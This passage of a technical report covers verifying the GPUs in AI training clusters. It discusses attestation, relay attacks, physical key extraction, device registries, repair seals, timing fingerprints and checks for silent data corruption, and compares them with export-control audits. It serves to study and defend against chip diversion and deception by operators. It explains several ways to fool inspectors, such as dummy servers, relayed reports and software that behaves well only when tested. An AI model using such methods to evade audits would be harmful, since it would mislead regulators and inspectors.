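The alleged smuggling scheme described in the first section involved substitution on a far larger scale. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion in servers between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged dummy servers in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and reused some of them to try to pass an inspection by the U.S. Department of Commerce. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China.

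The dummies didn't work, so none of them could have signed an attestation report. If a manufacturer records the GPUs' keys before shipping, an inspector can start a few servers chosen at random, request reports and compare their keys with the record. Even if only half of a large consignment were dummies, a random sample of ten would include at least one about 99.9% of the time. But the inspector needs power, a network connection and a trusted verifier, and a warehouse full of boxed servers may have none of these.

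### Reports from another machine

A dummy with a working network connection could pass even this test by forwarding the inspector's request to the real server elsewhere and sending back the reply. The signature would be genuine, the nonce correct and the key on the list. Because of this relay problem, a valid report shows that the device with that key received the request, but not that it is the device the inspector is looking at.

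The same thing could happen inside a cluster. If the technician who stole the GPU from slot 5 keeps it running elsewhere and controls the software on server 1,207, that software can forward requests for slot 5 to the stolen GPU. The replacement then appears to pass step 4 as well.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which the attacker combines evidence from different machines. The attacker runs a confidential virtual machine on their own server but presents TPM evidence from an honest server in a data centre. Comparing the two sets of boot measurements may not expose the substitution, because servers with the same firmware and software produce the same values. In the example cluster, 4,096 servers start from one image, so any of them could supply correct-looking boot measurements for any other.

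Attesting the server makes relaying harder, because relaying requires control of something that handles the request, usually the server's software. If the TPM's quote shows that server 1,207 started the approved kernel and driver, that software should query the GPUs in that server's slots. An attacker would have to relay the TPM's quote too, and the reply would have to come from the TPM on the operator's list for that server. An attacker could still relay requests by changing the kernel after start-up or by adding hardware between the processor and the GPU.

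In October 2025, researchers showed how little it can cost to produce false evidence with physical access to a server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *Poster: TEE.fail*, report that they extracted attestation keys from Intel processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation using a report from a different computer. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected part of a processor in which confidential computing takes place.)

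Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. In the new result, the GPU's report came from a real GPU, but the processor's evidence was false. That evidence is meant to show that the workload is running in a protected environment connected to that GPU. The result doesn't show that anyone can extract a key from a GPU. A cluster in ordinary mode doesn't have this processor evidence, so its operator has to prevent relaying by other means.

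### When control of the building is enough

Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. Intel says no update can change the memory encryption in current processors, according to Chuang and colleagues. The weakness will therefore last as long as the processors do, and protection depends on keeping attackers away from them.

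For a company that trains models in its own building, this is a reasonable division of work, because an intruder who comes in over the network can't carry out a physical attack. According to the forum post, such an attack would also be hard to hide in a large data centre. The attackers would have to get equipment past guards and biometric checks, install it on a live server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know about it.

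The argument is weaker against insiders. A repair technician has permission to pass the guards and open the server, and according to the post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. The argument doesn't apply to a server that is at a repair company or in a hall that the operator shares with others. An attacker can also use a stolen key long after losing access to the server. Intel's processors have a reset that gives the platform a new identity, so an operator that relies on their attestation should reset a server when it comes back from outside and then record the new identity.

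An outside inspector can't rely on the operator's control of the building, because the operator is the party under suspicion. Rezabek and colleagues trust cloud providers partly because a provider caught attacking its own customers' machines would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it gained. An AI company that wants to conceal a training run, by contrast, would benefit directly from the deception and may have no customers in the building to lose.

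### Lists of known devices

An operator can start its list of GPU identity keys before the hardware arrives if the manufacturer sends the keys separately from the shipment. A GPU substituted in transit will then have a key that isn't on the list. If the operator instead records the keys of whatever GPUs arrive, it will add the substitute's key to the list, and every later check will accept the substitute.

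Google now publishes such a list for processors. Its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer can check whether a confidential virtual machine is running on a Google host.

1. The customer requests a report from the virtual machine and checks its signature and nonce.
2. The customer's software reads the processor's unique identifier from the certificate that comes with the report.
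3. It looks up that identifier in Google's public registry. If Google has registered the host, the entry gives its zone and the date on which Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.
4. It checks that the report also contains a hash of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number.

The last step prevents someone from passing off one virtual machine's report as another's. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the registry to its verification software. Flashbots says users can now tell whether a report comes from a Google data centre or "potentially someone's basement". The Ritual engineer had earlier pointed out that anyone could run Google's published start-up firmware on their own Intel server and get a report that looked the same.

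Google's registry doesn't include GPUs, and a zone is much larger than a building, let alone a slot. An AI company might also not want to publish its list, because the number of entries would reveal its cluster's size. But it could give an auditor the hash of the list, as with the run record, and show individual entries on request.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, describes a service that runs trained AI models for Apple's customers, partly on Google's servers, in a fleet that includes NVIDIA GPUs. To reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, Apple maintains an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet, so no server's record can be deleted. A training cluster could use the same structure, adding an entry for each repair, replacement and retirement.

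### Endorsement by the owner

Other people can't easily use an operator's private list. To solve this, the operator can sign a certificate for each device, which anyone can check with the operator's public key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes this for processors with confidential computing, as a defence against attacks like TEE.fail.

To enrol a machine, an administrator checks the processor maker's certificate or the machine's report and reads the chip's unique identifier from it. The organisation then signs a certificate containing that identifier. Later, a verifier attests the machine in the usual way, checks the organisation's certificate, and compares its identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. If they differ, the report came from another machine.

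An attacker who extracts an attestation key from a processor at home can forge that processor's reports, but the maker's certificate still ties the key to that processor. The forged reports fail because the organisation never signed a certificate for that processor. TEE Anchor uses the chip's identifier rather than its attestation key because the key changes with security updates, just as a GPU's does with new firmware.

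Sakurai tested the system on virtual machines at Google and Microsoft, repeating each measurement at least 200 times. The extra check added 5.2 milliseconds for Intel's TDX, 36% more than ordinary verification, and 5.5 milliseconds for the older SGX technology. Enrolling a processor took about 6 to 7 milliseconds. The system also supports AMD and Arm processors, though Arm's technology was available only in an emulator.

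The tests didn't include GPUs, but an operator with its own certificate service could apply the same idea to each GPU's identity key. If the times were similar, enrolling all 32,768 GPUs in the example cluster would take about four minutes of computing, and the extra check would add about three minutes to each round, or a few seconds on a server with many cores. The harder part would be keeping the certificates accurate, because with about seven hardware faults a day, the operator would regularly have to issue and revoke them.

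Intel is developing a similar scheme. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. In the post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts the necessary identifiers. Sakurai notes that the scheme covers only Intel technologies, which would be a drawback for a cluster with NVIDIA GPUs and perhaps AMD processors.

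Both schemes show who claimed a machine when its certificate was issued, but not where the machine is now. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building. The machine would continue to pass until the endorsement expired or someone updated the inventory. Week-long certificates would shorten this period, but only if someone confirms that the machine is present before each renewal.

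An outside inspector faces a further problem, because the owner can sign certificates for as many machines as it likes. If dummies at one site relay reports from real GPUs at another, the owner's certificates will be valid for all of them. Sakurai's design assumes an honest organisation that protects its own machines, and excludes attackers who can physically reach them.

### Tying a report to a machine and a site

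Rezabek and colleagues' method, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), is meant to show that all the evidence comes from one physical server in a known data centre. It combines the processor's evidence with evidence from a TPM whose certificate comes from the data centre's owner. The stronger of its two versions works as follows.

1. The server measures its firmware, its operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) as they start, and stores the measurements in its TPM.
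2. A virtual TPM, a software version for use by the virtual machine, creates a signing key that works only if the server has started the approved software.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the corresponding public key in its own attestation report, and the physical TPM signs a statement about the same key.
4. The verifier checks both sets of evidence, the nonce, and whether the measurements they have in common agree.

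The owner's certificate identifies the physical TPM, and the shared key connects it to the virtual machine. If an attacker relays TPM evidence from an honest server, the key in that evidence won't match the hash in the virtual machine's report. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that this check defeats relaying even when the attacker controls all the server's ordinary software. They built a prototype on Intel servers at Google. According to Sakurai, they measured about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 milliseconds for one from a virtual TPM. At 550 milliseconds each, quotes from the example cluster's 4,096 servers would take 38 minutes in sequence, but the servers could all produce them at the same time.

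The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that the data centre's owner issues honest certificates. The evidence covers the processor and the virtual machine but not the GPU, which has to be tied to the server separately, e.g., through the encrypted connection described in the section on servers and racks.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project with a similar name, relies on witnesses. Its members jointly manage a signed registry that links processors' identifiers to physical locations, and new entries need a majority vote. This reduces the need to trust any single owner, which an outside inspector would want. But the Ritual engineer writes that only the lowest of the alliance's three planned levels was operating in 2026, with people checking processors one by one, and that this doesn't scale. Few machines had been verified by the end of 2025, when zkVerify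 (2025), an alliance member, described a verification ceremony and announced that "a sixth machine" would follow within weeks.

If each server takes ten minutes, witnesses would need about 683 hours to register the example cluster once. They would also have to return whenever a technician replaced a processor, or a GPU if the registry included GPUs. For a large training cluster, witnesses might more practically watch the first enrolment and then check a random sample of later repairs.

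### Seals, inspection and two-person repair

Attestation can't detect a component that has no key and doesn't change any measurement, so people have to inspect the hardware for it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company protected the servers it built for the service in 2024. At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. The server gets a certificate for its keys only after these checks.

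Inspectors can compare a board with the images, since few people could spot one extra chip from memory. The seal and the switch help to show whether anyone opened the server during shipping. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that an outside body could certify a site in a similar way, using sensors that detect physical access to the machines.

Seals are harder to maintain in a training cluster because technicians have to break them to make repairs. The example cluster would have about 660 hardware faults during its 90-day run, and each might lead to a repair. The operator could require the following steps for each repair.

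1. Two technicians check that the seal is intact and that its number matches the record, then open the server under an approved ticket.
2. They photograph the inside before touching anything.
3. One makes the repair while the other watches and notes which parts go in and out.
4. They photograph the inside again, close the server and apply a new numbered seal.
5. The verifier attests every device in the server, and someone who wasn't present compares the photographs with the reference images.

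If each repair takes an hour, the second technician adds about 660 hours of work over the run, whereas checking every GPU's label by hand once would take 2,700 hours.

Two dishonest technicians can still cooperate. Suppose the operator has 20 technicians, two of them dishonest, and picks a pair at random for each repair. The chance of picking those two is 1 in 190, so over 660 repairs it should happen three or four times. Random pairing does prevent them from choosing the server and the day. The operator could reduce the risk further by drawing the two technicians from separate teams or employers, or by having a different pair reopen some of the repaired servers.

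Servers that nobody has repaired need occasional inspection too. If 41 of the 4,096 servers (1%) contained an added component, opening 300 at random would find at least one of them about 96% of the time, provided the inspectors recognised the component. If only one server contained it, the chance would be 7%. Because sampling would probably miss a single listening device, the operator depends on seals, cameras and control over who enters the hall to guard against one.

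None of these measures helps if someone altered the chip before the factory installed its key. NVIDIA certifies the altered chip, the operator records its key on delivery, and the factory's images show a normal board. Apple's 2026 design offers some protection against a dishonest or compromised supplier. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, its software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so corrupting one isn't enough. But a second root of trust can check only the firmware and configuration available to it, and an alteration to a GPU's arithmetic circuits may not change either.

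An operator could send a few chips from each delivery to a laboratory, but taking a chip apart usually destroys it, and the findings may not hold for the rest of the delivery. It could also compare the chips' calculations with those of hardware from another source, though this would reveal an alteration only if the test happened to trigger it. For the longer term, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest chips whose designs outsiders can verify and whose keys come from tiny physical differences between chips instead of a number installed at the factory. The Ritual engineer describes a project to build a signing device of this kind as a four-year research programme.

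## Timing fingerprints and computation checks

Someone who extracted a GPU's signing key in a laboratory could use it to sign reports from a different machine. A valid signature is also not evidence that the GPU calculates correctly. An operator can partly address both problems by testing how the GPU behaves. Timing measurements may show whether it is the same GPU as before, and comparing calculations can show whether its results are right.

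### Memory delays as a fingerprint

A GPU contains many small processors, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). They share a fast memory, the L2 cache, whose parts lie in different places on the chip. The time a read takes therefore depends on which SM makes it and which part of the cache holds the data.

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, mapped these delays on a data-centre GPU with 142 SMs. Their program lets one SM at a time read from one place in the cache. Each read must finish before the next one starts, so the total time divided by the number of reads gives the delay for that route. The delays ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, while repeated measurements of one route typically differed by less than a hundredth of a cycle. A simple formula explains 87% of the variation:

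L(s, r) = μ + a(s) + b(r)

Here μ is the average delay, a(s) is the effect of the SM's position, and b(r) is the effect of the place in the cache. The chip's design fixes much of this pattern, but individual chips depart from it. Alpay and Başaran think the most likely causes are small manufacturing variations and which SMs are switched off. Two of the 144 SMs on the L40's chip are switched off, and these can differ from one L40 to the next.

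In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay tested whether such a map could serve as an identity check for tenants without access to attestation. They rented five NVIDIA GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They kept the RTX 5090 under full load for six hours and recorded its map about once a minute. The median variation in an SM's delay was 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay.

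They then compared the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000. They rescaled each SM's measurements to remove differences in overall speed, leaving only the shape of the pattern. A simple classifier assigned all 358 SMs to the correct GPU.

That result doesn't show that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 are different products, with 170 and 188 active SMs and different amounts of cache. A technician who steals an H200 will probably replace it with another H200, and the experiment didn't test that case.

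Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this limit and cite two earlier papers as evidence that chips of the same model can be told apart. But both papers describe ways to identify the work a GPU is doing, not the individual chip. In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) worked out which websites a user was visiting and the structure of a neural network running on the same GPU. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) identified programs running on a neighbouring GPU.

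### Telling apart chips of one model

Research on web privacy provides better early evidence. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) describes a web page script that times slow drawing tasks on selected parts of a GPU. Among ten identical desktop computers with NVIDIA GTX 1650 GPUs, the script identified the right computer 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers also swapped the processors, which had built-in graphics, between two other computers. The fingerprint moved with the processor, so it didn't come from another part of the computer.

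The method was much less accurate in harder conditions. On another set of ten computers, its accuracy fell from up to 93% to 50.3% after a restart. On a subset of 2,550 volunteers' devices, with ten recordings of each, it picked the right device only 9.2% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for guessing. A script in a browser has limited access to the GPU, so an operator's own software should do better.

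Alpay and Başaran compared two L40s. The chips had almost the same average delay, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the correlation between their delay maps was only 0.63. A classifier told the chips apart every time, even after they removed the difference in averages. This shows that two chips of the same model can differ, but a sample of two is too small to show how often chips in a large cluster would look alike.

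The largest of these tests on data-centre GPUs used 24 H200s. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, had one thread at a time on each SM race to add one to a shared counter, and recorded the number each thread received. The order varies from chip to chip, presumably because of similar small differences in delay. They enrolled each GPU with eight runs and matched later runs to the closest enrolled one. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and using the better match from two runs produced no errors.

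If a GPU always gives the same map, tampered software on the server can store a copy and submit it after someone removes the GPU. To prevent this, Tee and Happel's verifier sends a random number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. Different seeds produce different fingerprints, so a stored fingerprint won't match a new seed.

Other physical differences can also serve as fingerprints. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) lists an older method, G-PUF, which runs a GPU faster than its rated speed and records the errors in its matrix multiplications. On average, 55.6% of the response differed between GPUs and 9.9% between repeated readings of the same GPU. An operator would probably not want to cause errors in GPUs it needs for training.

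### Recognising the type of GPU

Timing can also reveal what type of GPU a server contains, without a record of each chip. Alpay and Alpay filled most of a GPU's memory with data and measured the delay from every SM to each of 64 locations in that memory, bypassing the cache. They then looked for the division of the SMs into two groups that best fitted the delays.

| GPU | Generation | Memory layout | Extra delay between the two parts |
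|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta | One area | None |
| H200 | Hopper | Two parts, with 66 SMs each | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Blackwell | Two connected chips, with 74 SMs each | 30 cycles |

The extra delay on the B200 is more than 300 times the variation in the six-hour test, so a verifier should detect it easily. However, the method might not distinguish closely related chips. The H100 also has a two-part cache, so it could look much like an H200, and the operator would still have to check the amount of memory.

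*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes small rounding errors that are the same on all GPUs of one model but differ between models. An operator could check a GPU's model by running a fixed calculation and comparing the last digits with those from a known GPU. Two H200s would give the same answer, so this test can't detect the technician's swap either.

### What a fleet would need

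An operator has to enrol every GPU before anyone can swap it. Tee and Happel propose doing this before the manufacturer sells the chips. Each of their runs takes about 2.9 seconds. With eight enrolment runs per seed, a GPU in the example cluster would need about 35 minutes to enrol an unused seed for every day of a 90-day training run. All 32,768 GPUs could do this at the same time, so the whole cluster would also take about 35 minutes.

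The error rate is a bigger problem. Tee and Happel's program had to find the right GPU among 24, whereas in the example cluster it would have to search 32,768. The number of pairs that it could confuse grows roughly with the square of the number of GPUs:

24 × 23 / 2 = 276

32,768 × 32,767 / 2 = 536,854,528

Even if accuracy stayed at 98.8%, the program would misidentify about 393 GPUs in every round. The perfect score from paired runs is not much more reassuring, because its 95% confidence interval extends down to 98.5%, which would mean about 490 errors per round.

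The operator knows which GPU should be in each slot, so the verifier only has to compare a new fingerprint with that GPU's record and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a set limit. A stricter limit catches more substitutions but causes more false alarms. If 1% of sound GPUs failed the check, there would be 328 false alarms per round. At one in 10,000, the rate assumed earlier for attestation, there would be 3.3.

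A loose limit is probably better. If 1% of substitutes fell within it, the check would still catch the other 99%, unless the attacker could try many chips and pick the closest match.

An operator would need about 30,000 checks without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in 10,000. Tee and Happel's main test had 480 runs. The operator of the example cluster could collect enough measurements in one round, and could use the enrolment records to measure how often two GPUs have similar fingerprints. But a single round would cover only one set of operating conditions.

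Changes in a fingerprint over time are harder to study. In a 24-day laboratory test by Laor and colleagues, accuracy declined slightly in one browser. Alpay and his co-authors ran tests under load for one hour and six hours, at 62 to 64°C. An overheated GPU runs more slowly, so an operator would have to test whether the fingerprint survives overheating.

Workload also affects how reliably timing identifies hardware. Alpay and Başaran trained a classifier on an idle L40 to recognise individual SMs. Under load, the classifier was right only 8.5% of the time, although the map of average delays had hardly changed. Retraining it on measurements taken under load raised its accuracy to 91.4%. Enrolment and later checks should therefore use the same conditions, for example just after a restart and a fixed warm-up.

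Repairs may change a genuine GPU's fingerprint. For example, switching off a faulty memory channel could alter the GPU's delays. The operator would then have to enrol the GPU again. If it relied only on the GPU's key to identify the chip, the new fingerprint would no longer be evidence independent of the key. It would be safer to re-enrol a GPU only after a repair that two people had witnessed.

A fingerprint also can't prevent relaying within a building, because the test takes almost three seconds and the trip across the local network adds far less than a millisecond. Tee and Happel leave open whether an attacker could simulate a GPU fast enough to answer without the real one.

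For now, fingerprints work best as a second check on GPUs that have been outside the operator's control. A mismatch would be a good reason to open the server. If a GPU has the wrong key, a matching fingerprint should not override that.

### Genuine chips that give wrong results

A GPU with the right key, firmware and fingerprint can still produce wrong results that the training program uses as if they were right, a fault called silent data corruption. Memory chips usually store extra bits that reveal corrupted data, but errors in the arithmetic circuits are harder to detect.

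The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. Computers store a number's scale in a field called the exponent. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, note that in a number format common in AI, changing bit j of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by

2^(2^j)

For j = 5, the result is more than four billion times too large. Changing the same bit from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor, which usually does less damage.

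According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), silent data corruption usually comes from hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress. A GPU can therefore pass its acceptance test and start giving wrong results weeks later.

Published rates of silent data corruption differ. Meta attributed 37 of the unexpected interruptions in its 32,000-GPU job, or 5.5%, to numerical errors and silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites 1.4% for the training of Llama 3, an earlier Meta model, and reports that Google encountered such errors every week or two while training Gemini. At Meta's higher rate, these errors would cause about 46 of the example cluster's 850 interruptions. All these figures leave out errors that nobody noticed.

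Errors that go unnoticed may do more harm than those that are noticed. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted calculations in different parts of two small language models during 1% of the training steps. Many faults caused a sharp jump in the loss, the measure of the model's error, which then faded. Faults in the calculations that decide which words the model relates to each other barely changed the loss at first, so an engineer who watched only the loss would probably have missed them, but they left the largest difference at the end of training.

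### Meta's comparison runs

Salpekar and colleagues report that tracing the 37 interruptions to seven servers took several hours to several days per investigation. After the 32 neighbouring parameters jumped by more than ten million, the engineers identified the faulty server using diagnostic tools and the parameters' position in the model.

Such a clear trail is unusual, so Meta also built a test that doesn't depend on one. It runs the same short piece of training several times, each time on a single server, and compares the results. This works only if healthy servers give exactly the same answer. Normally they don't, because a GPU running thousands of calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round after each operation. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000)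 + 1 gives 1.

Meta's test removes this variation as follows.

1. Every run uses the same data at each step.
2. Engineers turn off optimisations in the attention calculation, the part of the model that relates words to each other.
3. They force NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations to use only methods that always give the same output.
4. They turn off the feature that picks the fastest method automatically, since it might pick different ones on different servers.
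5. After a fixed number of steps, they compare the checkpoints rank by rank.

A server whose checkpoint differs from the others is suspect. The comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answer in advance, but if only two servers are compared and they disagree, it takes a third to determine which one is wrong.

### The cost of repeating, comparing and testing

The table compares several ways to look for wrong results in the example cluster. The overhead figure for selective repetition comes from tests by Xia and colleagues, and the other overhead figures are estimates.

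| Check | Cost | Hardware faults | Deliberate tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all the work on other GPUs | About twice the computing | Catches nearly all that change the results | Catches changed results if the other GPUs are sound |
| Repeat selected calculations on the same GPU | 1.65–6.76% more time | Catches random errors in those calculations | Can miss it, because an altered chip may give the same wrong answer twice |
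| Repeat a random 1% of the run on other GPUs | About 1% more computing, plus storage | Catches lasting faults but few brief ones | Catches lasting changes if the attacker can't predict the choice |
| Compare copies of the model | Probably small | Catches errors that stay in one copy | Misses changes that spread to every copy |
| Test each server for an hour a week | 0.6% of server time | Catches faults that appear during the test | Misses hardware or software that behaves correctly when tested |

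None of them would detect a device that copies the model without changing any results.

The selective method would add 1.5 to 6.1 days to a 90-day run. It repeats the calculations whose errors are hardest to detect later and uses less computation to monitor the rest. Xia and colleagues tested it on models with up to about a billion parameters, so the added time could be different for a much larger model. They also assume that faults are random and temporary. A permanent defect may produce the same error both times, in which case the comparison would miss it.

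An operator can save more time by repeating work only after a warning. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) look for potentially harmful changes to the model's parameters and recalculate the latest step when they find one. At Meta's pace, each warning would add about 20 seconds. They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. An attacker who knew what triggers a warning could avoid it by making smaller changes.

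Random repetition on other GPUs is the best defence against deliberate changes. The example run has 3,888 segments of 100 steps, one between each pair of checkpoints. Repeating 1% of them would take about 22 hours on the whole cluster. If tampering affected m segments, the chance of catching it would be roughly

1 − 0.99^m

This gives 1% for one segment, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. As in *SciCheck*, the operator should choose the segments only after sending the checkpoint hashes to an outside party.

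The repeated run can be compared exactly with the original only if both were deterministic. Making the original deterministic would mean turning off optimisations for 90 days, which could add far more computing time than the repetition itself. If the original was not deterministic, the operator has to accept small differences, and an attacker could hide a change among them. The repeated run should also use the same model of GPU, because rounding differs between models.

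Comparing copies of the model takes less computation because the job already maintains them. If the example cluster trains eight copies, all eight should have the same parameters after every step, and hashing each one would reveal any copy that differs. This check misses errors that spread to every copy. If a faulty GPU calculates a wrong change and sends it to the others, every copy applies the same error and the hashes still match.

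Xia and colleagues therefore compare ranks before they exchange their changes. Each rank works on different data, so its numbers legitimately differ from the others'. The method instead measures how much the numbers grow as they pass through a layer of the model, and flags any rank far from the median of the rest. This catches large errors, but a careful attacker could stay within the normal range.

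Meta's comparison runs are a form of periodic test. If each server were tested for one hour a week, about 24 of the 4,096 servers would be under test at any time, which the 64 spares could cover if repairs took three days. But a short test can miss a rare fault. If a GPU makes an error in one step out of 1,000, a 500-step test has only a 39% chance of including an error. Tampered software could also detect the test from its unusual settings and run correctly until it ended.

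Meta's errors were concentrated in a few servers, which suggests testing suspect servers first. If Meta had found and removed each of the seven servers after its first interruption, it would have avoided the other 30 interruptions.

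## Showing the records to an outside inspector

An operator that checks its own cluster chooses the nonces, runs the verifier, keeps the run record and employs the technicians. When it has to convince a government, a customer or a treaty partner, it could use any of these jobs to deceive them. For example, it could report a pass without running a check, or run real checks only on racks it knows are in order. A signed report is still just as hard to forge, but the inspector has to take over the parts of the procedure that the operator could rig.

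| Task | When the operator checks itself | When someone else inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the devices | The operator's inventory | The inventory, compared with the manufacturer's record of the keys it shipped |
| Choosing which devices to check | The operator's schedule | The inspector, at random, after receiving the list |
| Choosing the nonce and judging the reply | The operator's verifier | The inspector's verifier |
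| Confirming which machine replied | Control of the hall and the software | An inspector beside the machine, or a time limit on the reply |
| Keeping the run record | The operator | The operator, with the inspector holding recent hashes |

The operator can still collect the signed reports and pass them on. What else an inspector can demand depends on who the inspector is. A government can make inspection a condition of buying chips, and a customer can require it by contract, but a treaty partner gets only what both sides agreed to.

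### Fleet Intelligence and US export audits

The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US restrictions on exports of advanced accelerators to China. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the US must use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA's press release, which describes the service as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". NVIDIA also said it would continue to check equipment at customers' sites after delivery.

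Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported an earlier, narrower requirement in November. Cloud providers in that region had to enrol before they could become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Enrolment was otherwise voluntary, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

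The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about three times as many as the example cluster. This number doesn't show how well the service would detect diverted chips, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start or how an audit would check location. It also has not disclosed any penalties for providers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

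The software runs on servers controlled by the provider, which is the company under audit. An administrator there can turn attestation off, and an auditor should treat disabled attestation as a failed check. Fleet Intelligence also doesn't attest Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, which is a bigger gap. The auditor would have only unsigned data from the provider's server for those GPUs, so BIS would probably have to send someone to check them in person.

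The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation in both countries over suspected chip diversion, shows that a simple count of chips may not settle whether any were diverted. Tom's Hardware quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that NVIDIA had studied Megaspeed's GPUs and "counted every one". According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a lie at a Senate hearing on 3 December and cited reports that some of the chips had turned up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

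Huang told senators that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). He also said NVIDIA had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked.

A count of GPUs shows only how many were present on the day it was taken. If inspectors also recorded each GPU's identity key, they could later tell whether the same GPUs were still there and whether an operator had shown them the same GPUs at two sites.

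### What US law would require

Congress is close to making such checks a legal requirement. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass. The act would direct the Department of Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

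The proposal has become more flexible since 2025, when the Senate version in US Congress records would have required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days. The text that Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* gives Commerce a year to write a final rule and accepts several kinds of evidence:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for
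- location checks that time a reply to a trusted server
- other methods that Commerce considers reliable enough

The text calls the company statements "attestations", but no chip signs them. An operator could therefore comply without using any of the cryptography described so far. The final wording may differ from this June version, though Eastland's sources said the negotiators had made few changes.

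Huizenga's text would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The final rule could require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. If a coolant leak took a server offline, that repair period would begin, and the operator could use its maintenance log to explain why the server had stopped responding. The requirements would not apply to chips in the US, and they exclude general-purpose processors and network switches, so a GPU's host server could remain unchecked.

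In January 2025, alongside the Biden administration's chip export rules, BIS published conditions for trusted data-centre operators. Operators had to account for their chips at each site twice a year, including losses from damage, failure, relocation and resale. They also had to keep records for five years, maintain a chain of custody during shipping, and report theft or tampering within 30 days. The Trump administration has since scrapped the export rules, Fortune reported. With reports due twice a year, the example cluster would have roughly 1,300 hardware faults between one report and the next, and any of them might change the chip count.

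The current rules also cover who uses the chips, not just where they are. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. An operator can also need a licence to start supplying such a company from chips it already has. A GPU can therefore stay in its approved slot, pass every attestation and still do unlicensed work. An inspector needs the operator's contracts and job records to detect this.

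### Locating a chip by network delay

An operator can enter any address it likes in a form, but a reply over a network can't travel faster than light. Alpay and Alpay express this as a limit on distance:

r = ½ρκc

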